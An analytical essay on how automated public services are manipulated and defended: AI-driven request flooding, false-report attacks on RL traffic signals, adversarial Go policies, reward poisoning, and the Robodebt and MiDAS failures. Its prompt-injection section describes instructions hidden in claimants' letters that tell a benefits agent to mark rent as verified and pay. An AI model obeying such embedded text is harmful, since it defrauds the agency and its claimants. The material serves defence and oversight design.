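Manipulation means deliberately changing a system's inputs, training data or rewards so that the system acts for the manipulator and against its purpose. A service that counts anything inconvenient as manipulation will punish people for using it well.

A claimant who learns from the rules that the office needs proof of rent and sends a genuine lease is helping the system do its job, while one who sends a forged lease is manipulating it. An intermediate case is a claimant who discovers that the office's sorting program moves letters containing the word "eviction" to the front of the queue. Adding the word gives the program accurate information if the claimant faces eviction. Otherwise the claimant is jumping the queue, even if the letter avoids an outright lie by saying something like "I worry about eviction". Someone who turns down extra hours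 to stay below an income limit has deceived nobody, and if the government dislikes the result, it should change the limit.

A driver who leaves a jammed main road for a side street also changes a system's inputs, since the detectors on the side street count one more car and the signals may give that street more green time. This is legitimate use, because the count is true and the signals are there to move real cars. A thousand drivers who do the same can make the street miserable for its residents, but that harm is a side effect for the city to deal with. A shopkeeper who drives round the block all morning to keep the light green outside the shop is manipulating the system, because the only aim of the trips is to divert the signals from their purpose. The detectors count these trips correctly too, so a check for false data would miss the manipulation.

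### When AI-written applications overwhelm an office

Language models have made a harder case common. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that seriously strains a public service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents. In August 2026 they published 84 possible cases from 11 jurisdictions. For example, some German social courts largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

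In 87% of the cases, the cause was easily produced, legally sophisticated text that people submitted by hand. Requests had become more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, including 42 where both happened. Most cases involved ordinary users acting in good faith. In some, individuals cheated for personal gain, such as by submitting AI-generated medical certificates for disability benefit in Brazil. A few were organised campaigns, such as mass requests for official information and mass challenges to voters' registrations in the United States.

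The study does not show how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused. Schmitz and colleagues started with 2,288 services in 12 countries suggested by a language model, and kept those where officials or another credible source attributed a change in demand to AI. Officials did so in 58 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and in some of those the rise began before ChatGPT came out. The researchers argue that any other explanation would require many independent mistakes about AI's role. But the sources may not be independent, since officials read the same news, and an agency that wants to bring back fees has a motive to blame AI.

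An honest applicant who uses a chatbot is not manipulating anything, even if a million others do the same and the office falls months behind. The office exists to decide such claims, and a government has little reason to object that true applications defeat the purpose of a benefit. The office could cope before only because the forms were so difficult that many eligible people gave up. Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments deliberately keep such obstacles.

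An organised campaign that files thousands of valid requests to paralyse an office is manipulation, even though each request may look exactly like an honest one. The office can't see intentions, so it has to respond to something it can observe, and its choice affects who is harmed. Suppose that 1,000 people each file one request and a campaign files 500. A fee of $30 costs the campaign $15,000, which a well-funded group can pay, but it turns away everyone else who can't afford $30. A limit of five requests per person removes 495 of the campaign's requests and none of the others. The limit doesn't stop someone from sending a single letter of 4,000 pages, and it works only if the office can verify identities, which is one reason why Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity for the most exposed services.

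Governments had responded explicitly in 56% of the cases. They added obstacles in 14, made small changes to the service in 13 and introduced AI tools in 21. Australia considered charging for information requests again, and Japanese authorities blocked some submissions to a public consultation by internet address. Schmitz and colleagues expect obstacles to stop most floods, because such measures have worked before and are quick to introduce. They also warn that obstacles mainly deter poorer people and those with weaker digital skills, who may gain the most from a chatbot's help.

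In an office's old files, a careful legal argument may have been a sign that the applicant had a lawyer and a strong case. An AI tool for sorting the extra requests that learned this pattern will now rank any application written with a chatbot too highly and push back people who wrote poorly without help. Nobody has manipulated the tool, but the office still has to retrain it. Until then, staff should read a random sample of the lowest-ranked applications.

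## How learning systems are manipulated and how well defences work

The right defence depends on what the attacker can tamper with. Comparing two sensors can expose a forged reading, but not a false record in last year's training data or an instruction hidden in a letter.

| What the attacker touches | Example | When the effect ends |
|---|---|---|
| Observations during use | Reporting cars that don't exist to a traffic signal | When the false reports stop |
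| Other actors in the environment | Driving real cars round the block to hold a light green | When the cars leave |
| Training data or rewards (poisoning) | Recording payments as missed so that a reminder letter looks useless | When enough honest data arrive, or after retraining on clean records |
| Text read by a language-model agent | Hiding an instruction in a letter to a benefits office | When the agent finishes the task, or later if it saves the text |

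An attacker can poison a policy only while it is learning, but the poisoning may have happened before the agency bought it. The other attacks also work on policies that have stopped learning.

### The worst case within a limit

Ordinary RL looks for the policy with the highest average reward. To defend against an attacker, researchers look instead for the policy whose worst result is best:

maximise over π the minimum over c in C of V(π, c)

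Here C is the set of changes the attacker can make, and V(π, c) is the average total reward when the service follows policy π and the attacker makes change c. The reward must reflect what really happens, not what the attacker makes the system see. For each policy, the minimum is the average total reward under the most damaging change. The attacker in this formula knows the policy, so a guarantee of this kind doesn't depend on keeping the policy secret.

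The guarantee depends on C, the limit on how the attacker can change the readings. If C is too small, the guarantee doesn't cover what a real attacker would do. If C lets the attacker change every reading by any amount, the readings are worthless and the best policy ignores them, which for a traffic signal means going back to a fixed timetable. Whether the limit is realistic depends on locks, passwords and who is allowed to send data, which no calculation can check.

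The minimum is also hard to find. In practice, developers train and test against the worst attack a search has found, and a weak search makes a policy look safer than it is.

### False queues at a traffic signal

*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) simulated a real four-way junction in Cologne. Every ten seconds, a frozen RL policy chose which lanes got a green light, using queue lengths and waiting times that vehicles and roadside equipment reported by radio. The attacker could add false vehicles to the two lanes of one road but could not hide real ones or alter reports from the other roads.

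| Situation | Average wait, up to 10 false vehicles per lane | Average wait, up to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| False queues of random length | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Attack planned with an imitation of the controller | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Largest permitted false queue every time | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |
| Fixed-time signals, which use no reports | 38.9 s | 38.9 s |

To plan the attack in the third row, the researchers trained a model to imitate the controller using only what an observer on one road could see. It correctly predicted the controller's choice 79% of the time, compared with 99% for a model that saw all four roads, but attacks planned with the two models did similar damage. Always reporting the largest permitted queue, which requires no model, did at least as much damage.

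Adding up to ten false vehicles per lane cut the average wait on the attacker's road from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds but raised it on the other three roads from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. The attack is therefore more useful to someone who wants to jam the junction than to an impatient driver, who would save half a second. Drivers might gain more by working together. In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) trained simulated vehicles to pose as several vehicles each, which significantly reduced the group's total travel time. The benefit shrank as more vehicles joined, which would limit how far such a scheme could spread.

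The main results come from one of the more vulnerable controllers. When Saleh and colleagues attacked five separately trained controllers with up to ten false vehicles per lane, the average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds.

The last row of the table shows that the attacked controller still beat fixed-time signals, but this is not very reassuring. The fixed-time plan was probably poor, since RL rarely improves on a well-tuned method by more than a few per cent. A plan with an average wait of 15 seconds would have beaten the controller in both planned attacks.

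The comparison also depends on the limit placed on the attacker. In a separate test, the researchers gave an attacker full knowledge of the controller. The average wait was 17.0 seconds when the attacker could only add up to ten vehicles per lane on one road, and 56.4 seconds when the attacker could raise or lower every reading by a similar amount. By the worst-case objective, the learned controller is therefore better under the first limit and the fixed-time plan is better under the second. A city can't choose between them without knowing which readings an outsider could alter.

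Even the narrower limit assumes that the attacker has several false identities or controls the equipment that reports for the whole road, because one vehicle with one valid identity cannot pose as ten. The number of false vehicles an attacker can create depends on how carefully the city issues and checks identities.

### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

An attacker can also defeat a system without falsifying anything. In the board game Go, both players see every stone, and a program's opponent can influence it only by making legal moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The opponents played Go badly but won more than 97% of games by luring KataGo into serious blunders.

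The most reliable trick is to get KataGo to surround a small group of the opponent's stones with a ring of its own. KataGo fails to detect that the ring is in danger and loses it. The trick also worked on other superhuman programs that the opponents had never trained against, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. These games were played against the actual programs so, unlike the traffic results, the result doesn't depend on how well a simulator imitates reality.

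*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to its training games, and the improved program never lost to the original opponent. The researchers ran nine rounds of training an opponent to beat the program and then training the program to beat that opponent. They also built a new program on a different type of neural network, in case the old type was the cause of the weakness.

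None of the defences withstood newly trained opponents.

| Defence | New opponent | Win rate | Opponent's computing, as a share of the defended program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on known attack positions | Variant of the ring attack | 92% | 8% |
| Practice on known attack positions | A different trick | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The last round's opponent | 90% | 26% |
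| Nine rounds of attack and defence | An opponent trained separately | 81% | Under 5% |

The program with the new type of network also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program learns mostly from games against itself and so rarely faces an opponent that plays differently.

The defences did make attacks harder. When the program from the nine rounds searched very deeply before each move, the last opponent's win rate dropped from 90% to 42%. Training the separate opponent took hundreds of days of graphics-chip time. Few people would use that much computing to cheat a benefits office, but once someone has found a trick, others can copy it without doing that training.

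The defended programs learned too narrowly. They recognised the rings they had practised on but missed rings of a slightly different shape, which a human beginner can learn to handle after a short explanation. A fraud detector trained on last year's schemes may have the same weakness, and testing it on those schemes would not reveal the problem.

### Poisoned rewards and environments

Poisoning can do damage long after the attacker has stopped. Suppose a tax office has tried two reminder letters, sending each to 1,000 people. Letter A brought in 300 payments and letter B 250. The office now sends the letter with the higher recorded payment rate in 90% of cases and picks one at random in the rest. A contractor who earns a fee for each copy of letter B also handles the payment records, and changes 100 of letter A's payments to non-payments.

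Letter A now appears to work 20% of the time and letter B 25%, so the office switches to B. It then sends letter A only 5% of the time, through random choices, and A's average catches up with B's only after 1,000 more genuine results. That takes 20,000 letters, over which the office receives about 900 fewer payments than it otherwise would have. Without random choices, it would never send letter A again, so it would not discover the mistake.

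Saleh and colleagues mention earlier work that altered the rewards of traffic controllers, but they don't count this as an attack someone could carry out from the roadside, because the reward is internal to the system. Rewards in public services are often more exposed, because they may come from records that contractors type in or ratings that anyone can submit.

An attacker can also poison the environment by changing how the world responds to the system's actions while it learns. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, tested a shift in a system's workload, a similar change that can happen without an attacker. Using simulators, they tested three well-known RL systems for managing computing services by changing the mix of work, delaying the readings or deliberately altering them. They predicted that the learned systems would suffer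 more than conventional rules in all nine tests, but seven of the predictions failed.

Khilji and colleagues warn against reading this as good news for RL, because the conventional rule was often so weak that it collapsed first. With delayed readings, one learned system beat the rule supplied with its simulator by 965 cost units, but beat a rule like those operators use by only 23. Three of the nine tests involved a deliberate attack, which made small changes to the readings to mislead the system. In the simulators, these changes corrupted its decisions but not the overall result. None of the tests involved poisoned rewards. The study is better evidence about how to test robustness than about how robust these systems are. An agency testing a learned system under attack should compare it with the best conventional method the agency could use instead.

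### Why agents confuse documents with instructions

A language model used in a benefits office receives the office's instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text. It responds by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Nothing in this process separates the office's instructions from a sentence in a stranger's letter. If the letter contains an instruction, perhaps in white text that no human reader would notice, the model may follow it. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

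Databases once had a similar weakness. Programmers fixed it by sending the database a command with a blank in it and supplying the user's text separately, so the database never treats that text as a command. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent fix and may never have one.

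Developers can mark where a document begins and ends, and train the model to ignore instructions inside the marks. This makes attacks less likely to succeed, but training doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore those instructions. Filters that look for suspicious phrases are weaker, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C advises buyers to beware of products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether.

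The argument is based on how language models work. It gives good reason to expect that some attacks will always succeed, but without measured failure rates, it doesn't show how often they would succeed against a current model. Even a low rate matters for an agency that handles a million letters a year. If 200 of those letters contain a hidden instruction and the agent follows 1% of those instructions, it will probably do what an attacker wants about twice a year.

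The damage from manipulation depends on what the agent can do. Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give a hypothetical example in their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, May 2026). An agent approves purchases and has broad access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

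### Attackers can now search more cheaply

Guarantees that hold only against known attacks are becoming less useful, because AI agents make it easier to look for new ones. In November 2026 the NCSC warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* of "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using such agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agents work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively and learn immediately from failed attempts. For now, they are also easy to detect because they make so many attempts.

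The centre added that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. That is credible, because those attacks exploited familiar weaknesses such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs. But the report covers attackers who use agents, not attackers who manipulate an agency's own agent. An office could follow all the usual advice about passwords and updates and still have an agent that acts on an instruction hidden in a claimant's letter.

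Many ministries use commercial models that anyone can rent, so an attacker can privately test thousands of letters on the same model and send only one that manipulates it successfully. The ministry would not see the failed attempts.

### What each defence can guarantee

**Adversarial training** means training a system on attacks so that it learns to withstand them. It protects against attacks similar to those used in training. Raff and colleagues warned that it takes computing time and reduces accuracy, and developers also have to repeat it as new attacks appear. The Go results are strong evidence that attackers who adapt can defeat it. It is still worth using where most attackers only copy earlier attacks.

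**Cross-checking sensors** protects against false observations when the attacker controls only one source. For example, false vehicles reported at a junction never drive away. A lane releases roughly one car every two seconds, so a queue of 20 should send about five cars over the line during ten seconds of green. If a detector in the road counts none, the reported queue is false. An attacker who adapts has to falsify the detector's count as well, so the defence still works as long as the two sources are independent. It requires paying for a detector that radio reports might otherwise have made unnecessary.

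Saleh and colleagues propose a less resource-intensive defence, which is to check how fast a reported queue grows, but they tested no defences. If one car arrives every two seconds, a lane can gain about five cars in ten seconds, so a sudden report of 20 more is suspicious. An attacker who knows about the check could add the same 20 false cars gradually over 40 seconds.

The city also has to decide what the controller should do when a check fails. In the Cologne simulation, drivers waited longer under fixed-time signals than under the attack. If the controller switched to fixed-time signals whenever two sensors disagreed, an attacker could do more harm by triggering the switch than by fooling the controller. It would be safer to ignore the suspect data for that road and give the road its usual share of green time.

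**Limiting what one source can change** restricts the damage from an attack even if nobody detects it. In the simulation, halving the number of false vehicles cut the extra delay caused by the planned attack from 21.9 to 10.1 seconds. The tax office could similarly accept at most 40 of its 2,000 results from any one contractor. A contractor who changed all 40 would lower letter A's success rate only to 26%, still above letter B's 25%.

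Such a limit works no matter how clever the attacker is, but it fails if the attacker can pose as several sources. Three contractors working together could change 120 results. The limit also makes the system misjudge genuine cases that are unusual. For example, if a junction ignores any queue more than ten cars longer than normal, it will underestimate the traffic after a football match.

**Data provenance** is a reliable record of where each piece of data came from and whether anyone has changed it. It protects against tampering after the data leave their source, and it makes recovery much easier. The tax office could delete the contractor's records and recalculate both averages in minutes, whereas the owner of a poisoned neural network would usually have to retrain it. But provenance cannot show that a statement is true. A vehicle with a valid identity can report a false queue, and a landlord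 can sign a false letter. Strict rules about sources also burden people whose landlords keep only paper records.

**Narrow permissions** limit what a system can do after someone has fooled it. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. This protection works however the attack is worded, as long as ordinary software enforces the permissions, much as the mask on Interstate 24 removes forbidden speed limits. Telling an agent in its instructions not to make payments does not limit its permissions, because a hidden instruction could override that sentence.

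Narrow permissions limit what the agent can do on its own, and an attacker can still misuse whatever it is allowed to do. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 is to start by asking how much autonomy a system needs.

### A benefits-claims agent

Suppose a benefits office uses an agent to process claims for help with rent. All four types of manipulation are possible:

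- A claimant sends a forged lease, which is a false observation.
- A group of claimants submits small variations of the same claim to learn which ones the agent accepts. Each form may be accurate, as each move in Go is legal.
- Fraudulent claims that nobody caught enter the training data as examples of good claims, and the next version of the agent becomes more lenient.
- A letter contains a hidden instruction to treat the rent as verified and pay at once.

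An agent that can only read the letter cannot move any money, so the office creates the risk when it lets the same agent take other actions.

| Permission | What a hidden instruction could make the agent do |
|---|---|
| Mark evidence as verified | Trigger a payment, if other software pays verified claims automatically |
| Set the amount of an award | Pay too much on a genuine claim |
| Change bank details | Send a correct payment to the wrong person |
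| Approve payments | Pay a claim that nobody has checked |
| Write notes that other agents read | Pass the instruction to an agent with more permissions |

An office is most likely to overlook the first and last of these, because neither refers to money. It may believe that its agent cannot make payments, even though an older program runs overnight and pays every claim marked "verified". To find these indirect routes to payment, the office has to trace what happens after each field in the claim file changes. It should also trace which changes can lead to a payment being suspended, since a landlord or former partner could send a letter meant to stop someone else's benefit.

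Under David C's rule, the agent that reads a claimant's letter should be able to do only what the claimant could do. Claimants can submit evidence, but they can't verify it or approve their own claims. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance also recommends using separate agents for reading and acting. The reading agent could pass on only a rent figure, an address and two dates, in fixed fields with no room for a sentence. A second program could compare these details with the landlord's records and calculate the award. A hidden instruction could still make the reading agent report the wrong rent, but it could not reach the second program.

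The separation does not stop a forged lease, which contains a false fact and no instruction. Checking the landlord's records would catch many forgeries, and a limit on awards would reduce the losses from the rest. If the office pays at most $1,200 a month and reviews each claim after three months, one misleading document can cost it no more than $3,600. But if 500 people copy a successful trick, the office could lose $1.8 million before the first review, so it also needs an alarm for an unusual rise in similar claims. When the alarm goes off, the office should check new claims by hand. It should keep paying existing ones, because otherwise an attacker could cut off honest claimants by triggering the alarm.

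For high-stakes decisions, the six agencies recommend approval by a person as well as by more than one agent. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out letting an agent decide alone who can pay the rent. An agent that extracts the figures and drafts a decision for a caseworker comes closer to that advice, if the caseworker reads the original letter and not just the agent's summary.

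## Automated execution without a working human check

Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system both took officials out of decisions about benefits. The software applied rules that people had written, rather than rules learned from data, to hundreds of thousands of claimants without anyone reading their files.

### How averaging created debts

Australian law bases income support on what a person earns each fortnight, so that help arrives when earnings stop. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services looked for overpayments by comparing the income people had declared with the figures their employers had sent to the tax office. If a person did not explain a difference, the software divided the employer's figure evenly across the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year, and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. A Royal Commission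 later investigated, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints its overview.

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar the claimant earns above $100. Someone works for one fortnight without claiming, then loses the job and claims the benefit for the next fortnight.

| | Fortnight 1, in work | Fortnight 2, out of work |
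|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,600 | $0 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | $500 |
| Averaged earnings | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | $150 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | $350 |

This person owes nothing, but the software calculates a debt of $350, and the scheme's 10% penalty raises it to $385. If the person spends 13 fortnights in work and then 13 on benefits, the false debt is $5,005. Deanna Amato, whose court case forced the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, had worked full time for six months before she became a student and claimed benefits.

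Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who analysed official data for the commission, reported on Austaxpolicy that among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and no more than 10% of those on parenting payments had a stable income over the year. Most of the others had fortnights when their income differed from their average by more than $200. Some recipients had been overpaid, but the department could not use averaging to identify them or work out how much they owed.

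### The citizen has to prove the department wrong

The department had compared the same records for years, but it had treated a difference as a reason to investigate. Each year its officers reviewed the roughly 20,000 files where an overpayment looked most likely. They read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply details. Under Robodebt, the department treated the difference as a debt unless the person disproved it. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

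The department used the letters to ask about jobs from up to five years earlier, although it had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The department deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number out of the letters and told its officers to direct people to the website.

In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the department. It wrote to former claimants at addresses that many had probably left, and if they did not reply, it calculated a debt by averaging. By 27 January 2017, 76% of the people in the online system (99,404) had debts based on averaging. Some people did reply and confirmed that the annual figure was right, as the letter asked, but the department averaged it without having warned them that it would.

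### Five years of warnings

Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. By January 2017, newspapers had reported many demonstrably wrong debts and a young man's suicide.

In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the debts the system raised were accurate given the information available, and ministers cited this as proof that the scheme was lawful. But The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017) reports that the ombudsman also advised the department to warn people that averaged debts might be less accurate, and to take on the job of obtaining details of their actual income.

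Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled some debts because an average cannot prove what somebody earned. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so the pattern was hard to see from outside. A law firm gave draft advice against averaging in August 2018, but the department responsible never had it finalised. The government did not stop raising debts from averages alone until November 2019, when the Solicitor-General had given similar advice and Amato's case was about to settle.

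The commission's report of July 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found dishonesty and collusion intended to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

### What Robodebt cost

The scheme raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people, according to Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 of them and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion (all in Australian dollars). It settled a class action for $112 million in November 2020. That settlement did not reflect what the royal commission later uncovered, and the claimants' lawyers appealed.

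In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of $548.5 million (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). About 125,000 people will share $475 million of it, an average of $3,800 each. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that they will be paid at the end of 2026. Parliament passed a bill in September to exempt the payments from tax and income tests.

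The usual figure for the scheme's total cost is $2.4 billion. This is roughly the sum of the written-off debts and the two settlements, so nearly three-quarters of it is money that the government had no right to claim. The figure does not appear to include the cost of running the scheme. The government had expected the Budget package that contained Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt itself.

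### MiDAS and automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. According to Justia's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the software flagged discrepancies, sent questionnaires, decided whether claimants had committed fraud and started collection, including taking tax refunds and wages. It used logic trees, which are fixed sequences of if-then questions. According to a court ruling on FindLaw, the software found fraud when a claimant did not return the questionnaire or picked certain multiple-choice answers.

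*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015, and that its error rate reached 93%. The 93% comes from a January 2017 newspaper report, published while the agency was still reviewing about 31,000 more cases, so it may not hold for all the findings. Neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations. Some of the accused lost their homes or went bankrupt.

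Grant Bauserman's case went to the state's highest court. In December 2014 the agency told Bauserman to pay $19,910. Bauserman protested in time, but the agency took a tax refund the following June, before anyone had decided the protest. In September 2015 it declared its findings void and returned the money.

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven judges held that people can sue the state for damages over such a violation of due process if no other adequate remedy exists. The court let the claim go ahead without deciding whether the allegations were true. The state settled for US$20 million that October. About 3,000 people were eligible, roughly one in thirteen of those wrongly accused. According to the State of Michigan (2022), an earlier ruling had limited the case to people from whom the state first collected money on or after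 9 March 2015.

### What failed in each system

| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Unlawful, and wrong for nearly everyone with uneven earnings | Treated an unreturned form as fraud |
| Case-by-case judgement | No officer investigated before most debts | No officer decided whether the claimant had lied |
| Notice and appeal | Letters hid the method, and debt notices did not explain the sum | The agency took money while a protest was pending |
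| Warnings | Officials disregarded lawyers and tribunal rulings for years | The agency switched off automatic findings after 22 months |

Most of the harm from Australia's Robodebt scheme came from its rule of using employers' figures to raise debts against people who did not respond. Officers followed the same rule when the department ran a manual version of the scheme during 2015. Bringing officers back with the same instructions would have slowed Robodebt down without making it lawful.

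Removing human judgement caused more of the damage in Michigan. Fraud requires intent to mislead, and people fail to return forms for many innocent reasons, so even a better-written rule about unreturned forms would have been a poor substitute for asking the claimant. Robodebt's penalty was based on a similar mistake, the assumption that anyone with an averaged debt had failed to report income.

### What a learning system would add

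Robodebt applied the same rule to everyone, but a system that learned from the money it collected might have targeted the people least able to object. Suppose the department sends a false debt of $1,000 to 1,000 people in each of two groups. In the first group, 60% get the debt cancelled, but in the second only 10% do, because many are ill or have lost their payslips. If everyone else pays, the department collects $400,000 from the first group and $900,000 from the second. A bandit algorithm rewarded for the money collected would send more and more of its letters to the second group. It would learn from successful appeals to avoid people who appeal, but it would keep sending false debts.

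A model trained on verified payslips might also have helped by showing the department that its averages were poor evidence. But somebody would have had to collect the payslips, and Robodebt was meant to avoid that work.

A learned rule is also harder to challenge in court. The Federal Court was able to declare that averaged income does not establish a debt because anyone can describe how averaging works. If a department retrained its model every week, a claimant's lawyer would first have to find out which version made the decision, and the department could reply that it had since replaced that version. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, add that Robodebt's harms were predictable from the outset, but that learned models behave far less predictably than rules that people program.

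The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Such experts would have quickly found the scheme's use of income averaging. To review a learned model, they would also need its training data and a way to run test cases.

Carney doubts that, under the law before the commission's reforms, anything short of a change of government would have ended a scheme that had all of Robodebt's features except the illegality, or one that used a sophisticated learned model. The reforms have improved matters for individuals, but the workings of a new scheme could still be kept secret.

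### Why an official may never override

Many governments promise that an official can overrule the software. Bostrom and Yudkowsky doubted that this would work, because overriding the software puts the official's career at risk. Officials who override it and turn out to be wrong take the blame personally, but they can blame the software if they follow it. Bureaucrats already protect themselves with procedures that spread responsibility so widely that nobody is to blame, and an expert system's impartial verdict could protect them even better.

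The argument can be written as a simple inequality. Let p be the chance that the system is wrong in a given case, B the blame for a bad override, and b the blame for following a bad recommendation. An official who cares only about blame will override when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × B, which means when

p > B / (B + b)

If B is ten times b, the official has to be more than 91% sure that the system is wrong to override it. Given 100 decisions that each have a 70% chance of being wrong, this official approves them all, including about 70 errors. If following the system brings no blame, no certainty below 100% is enough.

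Officials care about more than detecting fraud. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, a contractor recommended automating decisions because the agency's staff were reluctant to find fraud, which they saw as "too punitive on the claimant". Staff therefore gave claimants the benefit of the doubt when the decision was theirs. The contractor regarded this as a fault in the agency's culture, and MiDAS removed that leniency.

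The Australian record fits the argument better, though not perfectly. Officers in the manual version of Robodebt raised averaged debts, but their instructions are enough to explain that. The tribunal members who cancelled debts worked outside the department and had little to fear from disagreeing with it. The ombudsman was also independent, but left the question of legality out of the 2017 report, to which the department had contributed heavily. Independence evidently helps, but a reviewer who relies on the agency for information can still end up agreeing with it.

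Neither these histories nor an agency's override rate shows how often an official who suspects an error will act on it. If officers change 1% of decisions, the software may be right 99% of the time, or the officers may be signing without reading. The agency can find out by planting files with known errors among the real ones, as airports do when they project fictional threats onto X-ray images. The human check is working if officers correct 45 of 50 planted errors, but not if they correct only three. In Michigan, most of the automatic findings were wrong, so a 1% override rate would have been enough to show that the check was failing.

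An agency can also change the incentive by requiring a written reason for accepting a doubtful recommendation as well as for rejecting one, and by holding officials equally responsible for both. B then equals b, and the threshold falls to 50%.

### Approval, samples, delay and reversal

Having an officer approve each decision before it takes effect protects everyone, provided the officer has time to check it. At Robodebt's rate of 20,000 cases a week, spending half an hour on each case would require about 286 officers working 35 hours a week. With 50 officers, each case would get about five minutes, which is too short to phone an employer.

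Reviewing a random sample takes far fewer people than checking every case and is very good at exposing a bad rule. If one debt in five is false, a sample of 20 will contain at least one false debt 99% of the time. A handful of officers could have found the fault in Robodebt or MiDAS in the first week. But a sample protects the people outside it only if the agency stops when it finds errors. A sample that small will also usually miss a fault that affects one case in a thousand. Reviewers also have to gather new evidence, because recalculating Robodebt's debts from the same annual figures would only have confirmed that the arithmetic was correct.

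The state loses little by delaying enforcement when it is collecting money, since it can still collect a genuine debt later. The commission recommended that staff not start or continue recovering a disputed debt unless the law expressly allows it. Such a rule would have protected Bauserman's tax refund, but not the 60% of people in the Australian pilots who never made contact. When those people did not respond, the department should have asked their employers, as it had the legal power to do. When an agency wants to stop a benefit, it has to keep paying during the delay.

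Reversal is necessary because every other check will miss some errors, but returning money years later does not undo the harm done in the meantime. Michigan gave refunds to people who had already lost their homes, and some were still failing credit checks in 2024. Reversal works best when it is quick and when one successful appeal leads the agency to check everyone in the same position. Australia's department did not check similar cases after its tribunal defeats, so the commission also recommended a system to bring important rulings to senior officials and to publish them. Carney judges that Australia has since restored the routes for individual grievances but neglected harm that affects many people at once.

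For debts, an automatic pause and checks on a random sample would probably prevent the most harm for the money. Findings of fraud are serious enough for an officer to approve each one. None of these measures suits a speed limit that changes every 30 seconds, so engineers have to rely on guards there.

### When a human check is only nominal

A human check is nominal if removing the person would leave every decision the same. The officers in Robodebt's manual version were close to a nominal check, since they applied the same rule the software later applied. An official who sees only the system's summary is also close to one, because the summary is unlikely to contain the fact that would change the decision.

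Appeals can also be nominal. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) describes current Australian systems in which a reviewer, even at the tribunal, can only order another assessment. The system then decides again, and if neither the information nor the rule has changed, the claimant should expect the same answer. A reviewer needs the power to substitute a different decision and enough independence to use it.

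Language-model agents make it easier to put the human check in the wrong place, because nobody directs each step. A manager could approve a plan to "resolve 5,000 income discrepancies" without seeing any claimant's file. Approval has to come at the step that affects somebody, such as sending the debt notice or taking the tax refund.

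## The case for safety measures against catastrophic outcomes

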